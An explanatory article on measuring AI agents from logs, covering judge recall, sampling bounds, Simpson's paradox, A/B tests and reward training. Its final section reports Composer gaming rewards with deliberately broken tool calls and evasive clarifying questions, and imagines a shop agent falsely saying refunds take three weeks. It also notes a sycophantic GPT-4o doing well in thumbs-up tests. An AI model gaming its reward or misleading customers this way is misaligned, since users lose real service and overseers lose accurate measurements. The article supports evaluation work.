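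A correction formula cannot help if the judge's findings never reach the report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) uses conversations with simulated customers to examine an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 conversations, the agent's automatic quality check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When no conversations are flagged, the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's recall.

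The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or the shopping cart under brand voice. The quality check didn't use these scores anyway and reported a failure only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A company can test for this fault by planting a few obviously bad runs and checking whether they appear in the final count.

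### When a sample contains no failures

The shop could have people read a random sample from the whole log instead of using the judge. Suppose they read 3,000 runs and find no failures. By the rule of three, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce a sample with no failures only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, that still allows up to ten failures a day.

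The calculation holds only if the readers miss no failures. In the coffee study, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 of them. The other found defects in only 8 of those 15, plus one more. If the shop's readers catch half of the failures in the conversations they read, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Readers can't catch failures that leave no mark in the log, such as a transfer that the bank later rejects, so the sample gives no bound on those. Last month's sample also can't be used to judge a version of the agent that the shop installed yesterday.

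### Comparing two agents

Even with perfect counts of success and failure, a log can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose the shop uses agents A and B side by side, and each handles 1,000 requests:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Agent B | 285 of 300 (95%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

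B does better than A on both easy and hard requests, but its overall success rate is more than 20 points lower because it handled seven times as many hard requests. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The shop can correct for it by calculating each agent's success rate on the same mix of requests. Together, the two agents' requests were 60% easy and 40% hard. With that mix, A would succeed in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of cases and B in 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

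Real comparisons have the same problem in a milder form. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. Developers accepted 82% of changes to documentation but only 66% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look good. OpenAI's Codex had an overall acceptance rate of 77.9%, against 61.6% for Cognition's Devin, but Devin was ahead on changes to software tests, by 64.7% to 59.6%.

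That lead could be due to chance. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents on one type of task at a time, and only six of the 64 comparisons were statistically significant. Codex was far ahead on bug fixes, though, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole gap between the agents. Acceptance also depends on who is reviewing. Pull requests by GitHub's Copilot received 4.9 reviews on average and those by Codex 1.4, perhaps because the projects had different habits or the changes differed in difficulty. The log labels a change as a bug fix but doesn't record how hard the bug was or how strict the project's reviewers were.

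The correction for request mix works only for recorded differences. If a shop employee sends angry-sounding customers to agent B, B gets harder cases within every category, and adjusting by category can't correct for that difference.

The shop can compare two agents fairly by having software assign each new customer to one of them at random. The assignment then doesn't depend on how easy the request is, how calm the customer is or anything else about them, recorded or not. The two groups will still differ by chance, but the difference shrinks as they grow, and standard formulas give its likely size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, the shop would need about 6,700 customers per agent, or less than two days of requests. It should assign customers rather than single messages, so that someone who comes back to complain gets the same agent and the complaint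 counts against the right one.

The coin flip removes only the bias in who gets which agent. If the shop then compares the two by thumbs-up clicks, it will learn which agent customers like better in the first half-minute, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in such a test. Comparing them by money received takes longer, because the shop has to wait for the transfers. Anthropic also notes that A/B tests cover only changes that a company releases to users, and that they give little explanation of why one version did better. To find out why, an engineer still has to read traces from both groups.

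### When the agent learns the score

A log-based score can be a fair measure of an agent until someone uses the score to improve the agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, trains the model to earn more of them, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the method increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%.

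Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor had initially discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It would have seemed more careful if Cursor had looked only at the quality of its edits. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

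Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because users want to get things done and will react when they can't. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is a better model. Their argument depends on that condition, which may not hold when users can't check the agent's work before reacting. A programmer can run the code first, but the kettle customer had no way to test the promised refund.

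Suppose the shop chooses a more reliable measure and rewards the agent whenever a customer doesn't write again about the same order within two weeks. At first this works well, because customers who don't get their money tend to write again. Then the agent learns to tell customers that refunds take three weeks. Repeat messages within the two weeks become rare and the score rises, although the agent pays no more refunds than before.

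The payment company's records would expose this if the shop has kept them out of the reward. But they can also become less reliable as a measure. If an engineer tries 50 versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the best payment figures, some of its lead will be luck, so the shop should measure that version again on new customers before relying on the result.
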